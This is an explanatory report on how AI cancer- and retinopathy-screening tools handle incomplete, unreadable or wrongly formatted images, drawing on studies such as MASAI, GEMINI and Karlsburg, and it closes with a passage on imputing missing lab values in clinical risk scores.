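Some women can't complete the examination. In England, the woman in the first section who left after three X-rays because of the pain would have a "partial mammogram". Radiographers may use this category only if further images would not complete the set and they can image at least half of one breast. The service still gives a result, but the computer system alerts the reader that the examination is partial, and the woman receives a leaflet and a results letter that explain its limits.

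### Do cancer-detection tools check image quality?

Most of the evidence comes from two tools. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination a cancer risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Mia, made by the British company Kheiron, gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of cancer and recommends recall if the number is above a threshold. Neither tool's main screening study describes an output for requesting a new image. Both tools left some examinations unread, but that is not the same as a technical recall, because someone still has to look at the images and decide whether the woman needs to come back.

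Suppose a service replaces one of its two readers with such a tool. If 100 women have inadequate images and each reader notices the problem 80% of the time, two readers whose mistakes are independent will miss the problem in 4 women, and one reader will miss it in 20. Real readers probably tend to overlook the same faults, so the actual increase in missed cases would be smaller than 16.

Agreement between the tool and the remaining reader doesn't show that the images cover the whole breast. Both may find no cancer because it is in the part that was cut off. Sending uncertain cases to radiologists, as in the Dutch study, helps only if the model rates images with part of the breast missing as uncertain. Software such as Vara's can clear mammograms without a radiologist, in which case only the input gate could trigger a request for new images at the reading stage.

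### MASAI: unread examinations go to double reading

MASAI, a large Swedish trial, offers some evidence on whether removing a reader reduces technical recalls. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports its first results, on 80,033 women. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to ordinary double reading and half to reading with Transpara. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the examinations that Transpara scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, so 92% of the women in that group had a single reader.

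Radiologists in both groups could order a technical recall. They ordered 38 in the Transpara group and 46 in the other, about 0.1% of women in each. The difference could easily be chance. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of almost half to a rise of about a quarter. The trial therefore gives no sign that single reading greatly reduces technical recalls, but it is too small to rule that out. The recall counts also don't show how many inadequate examinations the readers in either group let through.

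Transpara gave no score for 306 of the 39,996 women in the analysis, or 0.8%. Lång and colleagues do not give the reasons, but they report that these examinations went to standard double reading. This is the same reading the women would have had without AI, and it placed little burden on the service because there were so few of them.

The trial had no exclusion criteria, so it included women with implants and women who had already had breast cancer. Swedish radiographers take extra views of women with implants, with the implant pushed out of the way, and the trial team had Transpara set up to analyse those views too. A tool that accepted only four images would presumably have rejected these women's examinations.

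When a woman came back for new images after a technical recall, the hospital's system treated them as a new examination and randomised them again, so they could end up in the other reading group. The researchers still counted her in her original group.

### GEMINI: from 17,421 women to 10,889

The GEMINI study tested the breast screening tool Mia in the Grampian region of Scotland. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to everyone who attended screening between February and October 2023.

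| Step | Women removed | Women remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Attended screening | | 17,421 |
| Opted out | 93 | 17,328 |
| Had a technical recall | 175 | 17,153 |
| Images never sent to the tool, because of an IT fault | 4,992 | 12,161 |
| Not read, under the tool's exclusion criteria | 1,260 | 10,901 |
| Included in the evaluation | | 10,889 |

The paper does not explain the difference of 12 between the last two rows. The evaluation included 62.5% of the women who attended.

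The largest loss came from an old coding error that logged radiographers out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women never went to Mia. Human readers detected cancers at almost the same rate in these women as in the rest, at 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000. That is what one would expect from a fault unrelated to the patient, so it probably did little to distort the study's results. In a service that relied on the tool, however, it would have left more than a quarter of women without the AI check.

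The 1,260 unread examinations are different because they were often excluded for reasons related to the woman's body or how her examination went. To reach Mia, an examination needed exactly one image of each of the four standard views, and the file header had to record the woman as female. This excluded women with one breast and women whose breasts were too large to fit in a single image per view. A blank or incorrect entry for sex would also exclude a woman whose images were good. Women with implants were not automatically excluded, and the evaluation included at least 64 of them.

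The results section gives the unread share as 10.4%, which matches 1,260 of the 12,161 women left after the IT fault. The discussion gives 10.8%, with no explanation for the difference. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the share was high compared with earlier studies of other tools. They add that the improvements they found do not apply to women whose images the tool could not read, and would be smaller across everyone who attends. They estimate that their main arrangement would save up to 31% of human readings. If another 10% of women still needed full double reading, the saving would be about 28%.

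Every woman in GEMINI received ordinary care, because two people read every examination. Mia was an extra check. If the readers decided not to recall a woman but Mia flagged her for recall, senior readers looked again. They did this for 1,345 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. In all other cases, the readers did not see Mia's result, so they could not tell whether it matched their decision or whether Mia had rejected or never received the examination. A service that used Mia as a second reader would need to tell these cases apart.

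The study can't show how Mia handles an inadequate image, because the researchers removed all 175 women with technical recalls. These women made up 1.0% of attenders, about ten times the share in MASAI. The Swedish images may have been better, or the Scottish readers may have been stricter. It isn't possible to tell which from the recall rates alone, which is why English managers have to look into unusually low rates as well as high ones.

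### Why 0.8% in Sweden and about 10% in Scotland?

Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. MASAI ran Transpara on every examination in the AI group and counted those that received no score. GEMINI applied an eligibility rule, so most of its 1,260 were probably out of scope for Mia, even though a person could have read them. Each study used only one model of X-ray machine, so differences between machines within a study can't explain the gap. Neither paper breaks down its unread examinations by cause, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

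In the British mammogram database that Goldring and colleagues studied, 3,028 of 39,890 people (7.6%) did not have exactly four images, which gives an idea of how many people the four-image rule alone would exclude. The comparison with GEMINI is rough, but it suggests that the rule could account for most of the Scottish figure.

If 7.6% of the women in the AI group of MASAI, the Swedish trial, had more or fewer than four images, that would be about 3,000 women. Transpara failed to score only 306 women in the whole group, so it would have scored most of those 3,000. Those scores may have been very accurate, but the trial report gives no separate accuracy for women with missing or additional views. A low reject rate can mean that a tool works well on unusual examinations, or that it processes them as if they were normal. In either case, MASAI had a safeguard because at least one radiologist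 read every examination.

### When a good repeat image causes a rejection

Suppose a radiographer takes the four standard images, sees that the oblique view of the left breast is blurred and retakes it. The woman now has a sharp image of every view, but a tool that requires exactly four images rejects her examination because there are five on file. The tool would have accepted the original four if the radiographer had not noticed the blur.

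Of the 2,294 people in the British database with more than four images, 634 had had a technical repeat and 606 a technical recall. Goldring and colleagues point out that a four-image tool could in principle read these examinations, but somebody would have to select the right four images for each. If that selection worked for every examination, and nobody was in both groups, the share of people without a usable set of four images would fall from 7.6% to 4.5%.

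Software could select the images, but a simple rule such as "use the newest image of each view" would sometimes select the wrong ones. Blanks and colleagues distinguish repeat images, which replace a faulty one, from extra images, which add to the set. If the software kept only the newest of several overlapping images of a very large breast, it would discard part of the breast and pass on the rest as a complete examination.

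The information that separates the two cases may also be in a different computer system from the images. English radiographers record each repeat and the reason for it in the national screening system, while the repeat exposures are stored in the hospital's image archive according to local policy. A tool that receives only the images might be unable to determine why there are five.

Technical recalls can also split the good images across two days, because a woman with only one inadequate view returns for that view alone. A tool that treats each visit as a separate examination, as the Swedish hospital's randomisation software did, would get four images from the first visit, one of them inadequate, and a single image from the second. It would need to combine the three good images from the first visit with the new one.

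A tool that only counts images can also accept an incomplete examination. If the radiographer took the left oblique view twice and never took the right one, the examination would still contain four images. GEMINI's rule, which required one of each view, would catch this mistake if the labels in the file header were right. Neither rule would detect blurred images.

### Examinations in the wrong format

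Sometimes the images are complete and clear but the software can't open them. Researchers at an American hospital ran Transpara on past screening examinations, including some that used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices through the breast. The hospital had stored the original slices in a manufacturer's own format, which Transpara could not analyse. The developer supplied a conversion program, but it failed on 1,909 examinations, or 34% of the tomosynthesis group. In the end, the team analysed 3,183.

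Unlike in a technical recall, there was nothing wrong with the images, so taking them again would have exposed women to more radiation for no benefit. The remedy is for the hospital to export its scans in a standard format. The examinations dated from 2010 to 2019, so the failure rate reflects an old archive and may be much lower for new scans. A tool's error message should still distinguish "cannot open this file" from "this image is inadequate", because a clinic that got the same message for both might call women back unnecessarily.

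Transpara returned no score for another 1,598 ordinary mammograms and 76 tomosynthesis examinations, and the team could not determine why. Ordinary mammograms had about one unexplained failure for every 17 analysed, far more than in MASAI, although the two studies used almost the same version of Transpara.

The American team also followed the developer's advice to exclude women with implants, more than four standard views or a history of breast cancer. MASAI excluded none of these women. A hospital's setup therefore partly determines which examinations the tool can read, and one hospital's reject rate may be a poor guide to another's.

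### Software that grades positioning

A separate group of products checks whether the radiographer has positioned the breast properly. Most grade the positioning as perfect, good, moderate or inadequate. The software finds landmarks such as the nipple and the chest muscle, measures distances and angles between them, and converts the measurements into a grade. In principle, this could supply the quality check that cancer-detection tools lack.

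*AI-based image quality assessment of positioning in mammography* (Santner, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared a prototype from the French company Hera-MI with expert graders on 800 images from Austria and Switzerland. The experts judged 107 images inadequate: 47 craniocaudal and 60 oblique. The software flagged 13 of these, all of them oblique, along with 13 oblique images that the experts considered usable. If used to screen out inadequate inputs, it would have let through the other 94.

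A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. The software graded 77 of the 94 missed images "moderate", one step from inadequate. But it gave the same grade to 265 images that the experts considered usable, so rejecting every "moderate" image would have sent many women for needless repeats.

Part of the explanation is that the human graders looked for blur and skin folds and the prototype did not. The prototype was also less reliable when landmarks were hard to find, such as when the nipple did not stand out from dense tissue. The human grades are themselves an unreliable standard, because all three experts gave the same overall grade to only about 31% of the images, and the final grade for most of the others came from a majority vote. The paper's abstract and results section give different scores for overall agreement between the software and the experts, so the raw counts are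 a better guide.

Software of this kind may be more useful while the woman is still in the room. Sexauer, Riehle and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing breast positioning quality through real-time AI feedback*, studied a Swiss hospital where a program called b-box showed radiographers a grade within seconds of each image. If the program graded an image inadequate, the radiographer either retook it or, if they disagreed, discussed it with a radiologist. To measure the effect, a breast radiologist graded images from before and after the hospital adopted the program, without knowing when each was taken.

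| Period | Images | Inadequate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 working days before, 2021 | 1,728 | 13.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 working days after, 2021 | 2,330 | 5.4% | 32.3% |
| One week, 2022 | 269 | 4.5% | 47.2% |
| One week, 2023 | 250 | 3.2% | 28.4% |

The first drop in inadequate images is large and based on plenty of data. The later figures are much less certain, since 3.2% of 250 is only eight images, and the share of perfect images fell sharply in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and the hospital introduced new written procedures along with the software, so some of the improvement may have come from the procedures or from the extra attention to quality. The paper lists the software's maker, b-rayZ, among its affiliations. The study also excluded women with implants, pacemakers or surgical clips and those in follow-up after breast cancer, and some of these women are particularly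 hard to position.

The program's grades often differed from the radiologist's. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.33 between the program and the radiologist, and 0.77 between the radiologist and a trained medical student. Feedback can evidently accompany better images even when it is often wrong, perhaps because the radiographer can look at the image and overrule the feedback, which isn't possible with an automatic gate.

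If positioning software prompts a radiographer to retake an image, the examination ends up with five images, and a cancer-detection tool that accepts exactly four will reject it. A hospital that installs both types of software should check how the cancer-detection tool handles repeat images.

English services could not simply adopt these grades, because the guidance for mammographers describes the four-grade scale as "no longer acceptable" for assessing image quality and requires staff to use the programme's own assessment tool. A product trained to reproduce the old scale would need new evidence of how it performs against the current tool.

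### What UK guidance requires of AI

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises on major changes to screening, commissioned a rapid review in 2021. The review concluded that the evidence was too limited in quality and quantity to recommend AI for classifying images in breast screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes the committee's position similarly and stresses that it concerns the whole screening pathway as well as the software's accuracy.

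*UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) explains why accuracy on a stored set of images is not enough. Radiologists perform differently in a laboratory study than in a clinic, so the committee needs prospective studies of AI within the screening pathway. GEMINI is partly such a study, because its extra check ran live but the researchers simulated the arrangements in which Mia replaced a reader. Every reader in GEMINI still had a human partner, so the study could not measure how many technical recalls a service would lose if Mia replaced one of them.

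The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since replaced by a position statement from the committee, gave more detail. It required accuracy figures from UK women whose images had not been used to train the tool, in a dataset that represented the population invited for screening. It also required a pilot across a range of services before wider use. A representative dataset would include women with one breast, implants or repeat images. The guidance did not specify how to count these women if the tool returned no result, or who should read their mammograms.

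## What do eye screening tools do with images they cannot grade, and what happens to those patients?

In eye screening, software often makes the first judgement about whether images are usable, whereas in the main breast screening studies people decided when a woman needed new ones. IDx-DR, the retinopathy program from the first section, checks the photographs while the patient is still at the camera, so staff can retake them immediately. If staff cannot get a usable set, the patient needs an eye examination instead.

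### How IDx-DR handles a poor photograph

A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, which gives the sharpest vision. A quality algorithm, separate from the diagnostic one, checks the focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether the photographs cover the right part of the retina. Within seconds it reports whether the set is good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the area covered or the image quality. Staff can re-aim the camera straight away if the photographs miss the right area, but they can do little about poor image quality caused by a cataract.

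In the pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues gave staff three attempts to take usable images without dilating the patient's pupils. If all three failed, the program advised widening the pupils with eye drops. Staff waited until the pupils reached 5 mm or half an hour had passed, and then had three more attempts. If those also failed, the program reported insufficient quality as its final output. If a set of images passed at any stage, it went to the diagnostic algorithm, which looked for signs such as bleeding and small bulges in the blood vessels and reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy.

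The staff had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training, but 819 of the 852 people with a usable reference grading got a disease result, an imageability of 96.1%. Among the people who got a result, 64.7% needed one attempt, 11.7% needed one or two retries, and the other 23.6% got a result only after drops dilated their pupils. For most of that last group, the first set of photographs after dilation was good enough.

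IDx, which made the program, paid for the trial. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and its product is LumineticsCore. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists LumineticsCore as one of three systems cleared for this purpose in the United States.

### Who was missing from the trial's results

The trial's main accuracy figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed its procedures. These 73 differed from the other 819 in several ways.

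| | In the accuracy figures (819) | Left out (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 31% | 48% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that graders could not judge | 10% | 48% |
| Black | 28% | 47% |
| White | 64% | 47% |

The accuracy figures leave out about 13% of the Black participants and 6% of the White ones. Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference only for the lens. But they compared average ages, not the share of people over 65. And in a simple comparison, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Black participants and everyone else.

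However, the table does not describe the people IDx-DR rejected, because only 33 of the 73 had images of insufficient quality. The other 40 had no completed reference grading, and IDx-DR may have graded their photographs successfully. The lens figure is also hard to interpret because it combines cloudy lenses with lenses that the graders couldn't assess. It is therefore unclear from the trial whether the racial gap came from the program, the reference photography or the mix of patients at particular clinics.

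### Why some clinics have far more ungradable images

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, north-east Germany, which used IDx-DR without eye drops or retakes. The program could not analyse the images of 228 patients (26.1%), and staff could not get images from another 92 (10.5%). The remaining 63.4% got a result.

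The team ruled out retakes after a rejection to imitate a clinic with little time. It ruled out drops because they can, rarely, cause a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, and a screening service may have no eye doctor on site to treat it. The paper cites a Rotterdam study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people. A more common drawback is that drops blur vision, so the patient can't drive for a while.

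In the pivotal trial, about 193 of the 819 results came only after dilating drops. Without the drops, roughly 226 of 852 people, or 27%, would have had no result, which is close to the German rejection rate. The match is partly a coincidence, because the trial allowed three attempts before dilation and the German patients were younger. But the German team's measurements also suggest that narrow pupils prevented some results. Among the patients whose pupils they measured, IDx-DR gave a result for only 32% of those with a pupil narrower than 3 mm.

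Failure rates also depend on who takes the photographs. One nurse at Karlsburg failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. The program rejected 46.9% of a medical student's cases on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break, the rate rose to 18.8%. The student examined only 86 patients, so the daily rates are rough, but they suggest that the skill is quick to learn and fades without practice.

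A medical student at Temple University told MDedge about a similar contrast. In primary care, where medical assistants took the photographs, 42.5% were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer. The two groups of patients may also have differed. In the pivotal trial, complete beginners did much better than the staff in either setting, so immediate feedback, retries and dilating drops can apparently make up for much of their inexperience.

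The camera is a less convincing explanation. At Karlsburg, staff got no images from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with a Zeiss camera, but they may have tried it on patients who were already proving difficult. They photographed almost everyone else with a Topcon model that was also used in the pivotal trial. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement* reports that 1,992 of 1,996 images taken with the same model in the Retisalud screening programme were gradable without pupil-dilating drops. That is so far from the German figure that Retisalud must have had different patients, very good photographers, or both.

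Most reports fall between these extremes. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, IDx-DR gave no result for 209 of 1,350 patients (15.5%), and the study left them out of its analysis. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* found rates from 3% to 24% in the studies it reviewed. Six of those studies named cataracts or other cloudiness in the eye as a cause.

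*Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes 1,052 consecutive primary care patients at the Mayo Clinic. When IDx-DR could not grade a patient's images, staff routinely dilated the pupils, took new photographs and ran the program again. People also read images after the program did. Seminara, in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*, summarises the outcome as excellent gradability and no false negatives.

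### Lowering the failure rate in Ireland

Ireland's national diabetic retinopathy screening programme uses human graders, but it also gets ungradable sets of images, which it calls technical failures. In *Addressing Technical Failures in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, Brennan, Kelly and colleagues (2024) analysed 366,528 appointments between 2018 and 2022, at which staff usually dilated the pupils. The failure rate was 4.9% overall and fell from 6.6% in the first year to 3.5% in the last.

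The programme made several changes over that period. Staff began taking an extra photograph of each eye from a different angle, and the rate fell from 9% to 6% within a month. Graders could then piece together the clear parts of several photographs, which a tool that needs one good photograph of each standard view can't do. The programme also serviced its cameras more often, and the share of failures that dirt or damage on the lens contributed to fell from 46% in the first month audited to 4% in the last. The changes overlapped and there was no comparison group, so the effect of each one is unknown.

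Cataracts remained a problem. They were present in 52% of the 250 failures the team examined closely, and better photography can't do much about a dense cataract. Staff therefore began photographing the front of the eye more often, which documents the cataract and helps the programme refer the patient for treatment. A patient who never has the cataract removed may need an examination by an eye specialist every time screening is due.

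### When people can read what the software rejected

Experts can sometimes grade photographs that a program rejects as ungradable. Brennan and colleagues cite a study of real-time AI screening in Thailand's national programme, in which the software classified 14.8% of images as ungradable. A panel of experts agreed that only 64% of those were ungradable. At Karlsburg, about 5% of all available images were ones that IDx-DR had rejected, or would have rejected, but that ophthalmologists could grade.

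A second look by a human grader would therefore have made about one in 20 of all images usable in both places. That was about a third of the rejected images in Thailand, but a much smaller share in Karlsburg, where the program rejected many more. A second look is still worthwhile because it takes a grader only a few minutes and may save the patient a journey. But more graders won't solve the problem at a clinic where patients have narrow pupils and there are no eye drops to widen them.

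### When the software clears what people cannot read

The opposite error is more dangerous. Some evidence about it comes from *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, in which Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, where staff routinely dilate patients' pupils. The software's proposed role was to identify low-risk patients, whose images would then need no human grading.

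The researchers counted a visit as positive if the software found any retinopathy, could not assess the images or suffered a technical failure. These visits would all go to a human grader, who could find out, for example, that a cataract was hiding the retina and arrange an examination. This rule is sound because no patient gets an all-clear from an image that failed the software's quality check. However, the share of positive visits, which ranged from 23% to 74%, therefore includes unreadable images as well as suspected disease.

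But the rule helps only if the software recognises that an image is unreadable. The researchers calculated each system's detection rate for referable disease with and without the visits that human graders had called ungradable. Including those visits lowered the rate for all eight systems. EyeArt's rate fell from 98.2% to 97.8%, and MONA's from 84.2% to 75.2%. Among people aged 75 or over, MONA's rate fell from 76.2% to 59.1%.

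The paper's tables imply that human graders found about 5,600 visits ungradable. The two detection rates imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these and MONA a little over a third, so MONA would have cleared roughly 3,500 of them. Some of those images may have been clear enough for the software to grade, and EyeArt also raised more false alarms, flagging 40% of the visits without referable disease, compared with 14% for MONA. Still, the patients at those 3,500 visits would be considered for a specialist examination under the existing English system, but would wait until their next screening if MONA cleared them.

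Rudnicka and colleagues also tested a safeguard that does not depend on the photographs, counting patients as positive if their vision was 6/12 or worse on the eye chart at screening. (A person with 6/12 vision has to be 6 metres away to read what most people can read from 12.) This raised the lowest detection rate among the eight systems from about 84% to 87%. The paper does not report how many of the ungradable visits this rule would catch, but a cataract dense enough to make a photograph ungradable will often impair the patient's vision too.

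*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that the software marked no images from general practice as poor, while human quality controllers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. Excluding the poor images removes 62 cases from the paper's accuracy tables. The software had reported no retinopathy in 58 of those 62 cases. Human graders had recorded retinopathy in four, two of which the software missed. These numbers are very small, and the human grades on poor images are doubtful too, but the software's reject rate of zero evidently did not mean that the photographs were good.

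### Navarre: a disease score for every image

In Navarre, in northern Spain, family doctors grade retinal photographs, mostly taken without pupil-dilating drops, and pass doubtful cases to an ophthalmologist. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes NaIA-RD, a program that the region's public hospital service built for these doctors and introduced in July 2020.

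NaIA-RD assesses image quality on the photograph centred on the macula, the central part of the retina. If less than about 80% of the retina is visible, it proposes a referral. Unlike IDx-DR, it still checks these images for disease and shows the doctor a separate disease score, because a poor photograph can show disease even though it can't rule it out. One visible haemorrhage is enough for a referral, even if the rest of the image is blurred. A high disease score on a poor image could also help a clinic decide whom to see first.

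The quality check had little testing on local patients. Three ophthalmologists labelled 489 eyes for the main test, and only 15 were ungradable. With so few, the estimated share of ungradable eyes that the program catches ranged from 27% to 80%. It did better on two public collections, catching 87% and 100% of ungradable images, but on the second it also rejected 38% of the gradable ones.

Routing also depended on doctors accepting the program's proposals. NaIA-RD classed 12.2% of cases as ungradable in 2019, when the team applied it to old records, and 20.9% in 2021. Yet the family doctors did not refer more patients. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the doctors lowered their standards and looked for disease in photographs they would once have called ungradable. They suggest the pandemic may have caused the change, which they consider a reasonable adaptation that spared the ophthalmologists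 extra work. By 2023, the ungradable share had fallen to 7%.

Overruling these referrals may have been reasonable, but the study can't show that it was safe. An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases in which a doctor had overruled a proposed referral and considered 93% of them referable. But the sample came from cases in which the doctor had seen mild retinopathy, so it provides little evidence about patients whose doctor saw no disease in a blurred photograph.

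### Are the rejected patients more likely to have the disease?

The pivotal trial had only 33 rejected patients, too few to tell. Karlsburg provides a much larger group. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients there, many of whom were also in the hospital's other study. An ophthalmologist examined all of them through dilated pupils, regardless of the software's result. The paper doesn't give the disease rate in the unread patients, but we can calculate it from the percentages it reports.

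| | Patients | More than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR gave a result | 1,145 | 183 (16%) |
| IDx-DR rejected the images, or the set was incomplete | 473 | 84 (18%) |
| Staff could not get any image | 98 | 46 (47%) |

Patients whose images were rejected were about as likely to have the disease as those with a result. Patients without any image were about three times as likely to have it, and by the same arithmetic 29 of these 98 patients had severe retinopathy. Hunfeld and colleagues likewise found that staff got no images from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients.

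A plausible reason is that long-term diabetes both damages the retina and makes it harder to photograph, which is a clear case of informative missingness. Brennan and colleagues explain that years of diabetes damage the nerves that control the pupil, so the pupil becomes harder to widen. Diabetes also makes cataracts more common. At Karlsburg, patients with severe retinopathy had had diabetes for an average of 30 years, compared with 11 years for those without retinopathy.

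A patient whom staff couldn't photograph may never appear in the software's records, because there was no image to submit. A clinic that follows up every rejected image but keeps no list of failed photography sessions would therefore miss the group at the highest risk. This evidence comes from hospital patients who had no eye drops, and the difference in risk may be smaller in an ordinary screening service.

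### What happens after an ungradable result

In Ireland, a patient with a technical failure gets an appointment for a slit-lamp examination, in which a specialist looks into the eye using a microscope and a narrow beam of light. Brennan and colleagues note that fewer places offer these examinations than offer screening, so patients often have to travel further. A failure can delay diagnosis and treatment, although they did not measure the delay.

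It also doesn't report how many patients attend the examination. The pivotal trial, the English comparison and the Navarre study don't either, so the most important fact about rejected patients, whether they are then examined, is largely unknown. The closest Irish figure is for ordinary screening appointments, 18.5% of which are missed. At Karlsburg, an ophthalmologist examined patients at the hospital within a week of the photographs, but 75 of 1,791 patients still missed the examination because they had gone home, might have had COVID-19 or did not turn up. Attendance is likely to be lower when patients have to make a separate journey weeks later.

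Attendance after a positive result is a poor guide to attendance after a failed photograph. People who hear that the test found signs of eye disease have an obvious reason to go, while those who hear that the photographs didn't come out may conclude that nothing is wrong or expect somebody to call. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* describes a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults who were placed on the hospital's eye centre list through either a clinician's referral or an AI test. A single attendance figure for everyone on the AI route would not show how many came after a failed photograph.

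### Calculating end-to-end sensitivity

A short formula shows how much attendance matters:

end-to-end sensitivity = (1 − r) × s + r × f × e

Here r is the share of people with the disease whose cases the tool rejects, and f is the share of those people who attend the follow-up examination. The tool's sensitivity in the cases it reads is s, and the examination's sensitivity is e. The first part of the formula covers the people whose disease the tool finds, and the second covers those whose disease the examination finds.

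If a tool screens 100 people with the disease, rejects 25 and reads the other 75 with a sensitivity of 90%, it finds 67.5 cases on average. If all 25 rejected people then attend an examination that never misses the disease, the total rises to 92.5. If only 60% of them attend, the examination finds 15 cases and the total is 82.5. If nobody attends, screening finds 67.5% of cases, although the tool's published sensitivity would still be 90%.

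With full attendance, the pathway does better than the tool alone because the examination in this example is more accurate than the tool. Rejecting a case helps as long as f × e is higher than the sensitivity the tool would have had on that image. If 60% of people attend, rejection is better only for images on which the tool would find less than 60% of the disease. A clinic with poor attendance should therefore work on same-day retakes and pupil-dilating drops, or on getting people to the examination, before it makes the quality check stricter.

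The Karlsburg study provides data for the same calculation with real patients and two programs. IDx-DR found 90.2% of the disease in the patients it read, but only 52.7% in all patients. Poschkamp and colleagues also ran RetCAD, which gives a disease score for every patient with an image, even when it marks the image as very poor and recommends referral. At the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD found 70.4% of the disease in patients with images and 60.1% in all patients. Both programs leave some patients unread, and the next table shows the share of all disease found if different proportions of those patients attend an examination.

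| Attendance among unread patients | IDx-DR | RetCAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 60% |
| 60% | 78% | 69% |
| All | 94% | 75% |

The table assumes the ophthalmologist's examination is always correct and uses RetCAD's score even for images it marked as poor. If no patients with ungraded images attend follow-up, RetCAD finds more disease because it grades more patients' images. If more than about 27% of them attend, IDx-DR finds more disease. However, 900 of the 1,716 patients would need to see an ophthalmologist with IDx-DR, compared with 369 with RetCAD.

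With the lower threshold that the team recommends, RetCAD would find about 95% of the disease if every patient with unread images attended, and 766 patients would need an appointment. The team chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on others.

The formula counts disease as found as soon as the tool reports it. Counting the people who reach an eye specialist requires multiplying the first part by g, the share of people who attend after a positive result. In the earlier example, if 80% attend after a positive result and 60% after an ungradable one, then 54 of the 100 people with the disease reach a specialist through a positive result and 15 through a rejection, or 69% in all. This figure still ignores delay, since a person who attends after a year counts the same as one who attends the next day.

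## What goes wrong when a tool fills in missing clinical data?

An eye clinic can reject every doubtful photograph and still get results for most of its patients. But doctors order most tests only when they see a reason to, so many health records are incomplete, and rejecting them all would leave many patients without a risk score. Designers of risk scores therefore usually impute the missing values.

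A small invented score shows how much can depend on the value they choose. Suppose a hospital uses one blood test, lactate, to estimate the risk of death in patients with a serious infection:

logit(risk) = −4 + lactate

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4 − lactate)), with lactate in millimoles per litre. A woman on the ward has a lactate of 4, but nobody has measured it today.

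| Lactate in the formula | Where it comes from | Risk on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Her true value, if someone had measured it | 50% |
| 1 | A "normal" default | 4.7% |
| 2 | Yesterday's test | 11.9% |
| 2.5 | The average of 1 and 4 | 18% |

Filling in the average lactate gives the wrong risk even for a group as a whole. If half of the patients like her have a lactate of 1 and half have 4, their risks are 4.7% and 50%, so their average risk is 27%. Filling in the average lactate of 2.5 gives a risk of 18%. If the ward acts on any risk above 20%, it will do nothing for these patients, even though their average risk is well over the limit.

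The gap arises because the curve that turns lactate into risk bends upwards in this range, so the high value adds more risk than the low value takes away. Above 50% risk, the curve bends the other way, and inserting the average lactate overstates the risk. For example, if lactate values of 4 and 7 were equally likely, the average risk would be 73%, but inserting 5.5 would give 82%.

### Ways to fill a gap for one patient

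The simplest method is to fill in a fixed default, such as a normal value or the population average. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) predicted which ward patients at Duke University Hospital would soon die or need intensive care. One of its methods replaced each missing test result with the midpoint of the test's normal range. For lactate that is 1.35, which would give the woman a risk of 6.6% in the invented score.

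Carrying the last value forward means using the patient's most recent result, however old, unless the designer sets a time limit. Software can also take a value from elsewhere, such as another hospital's records, a home blood pressure monitor or the weight the patient reports.

Regression imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other data. If people with the woman's heart rate and blood pressure have an average lactate of 3.5, the software inserts 3.5 and reports 38%. That estimate is closer to the truth than any default in the table, but it is still a single guess, which the screen may show as a measurement.

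Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for the missing input, calculates a risk from each and averages the risks. If half the draws were 1 and half were 4, the averaged risk would be 27%, which is correct for the group. However, the method is awkward to use on live cases. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that the usual version has to be refitted to the original data and the new patient's data together, and a clinic often can't access the original data.

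A missing-value indicator is an extra input that records whether a test is missing. In the invented score, the model could use −4 + lactate for tested patients and one fixed number for everyone else. If 8% of untested patients in the training data died, the model would learn a default risk of about 8% for every new untested patient. Some models built from decision trees also learn how to handle missing values, but without a separate indicator. They send patients with a missing value down whichever branch gave the best predictions in training.

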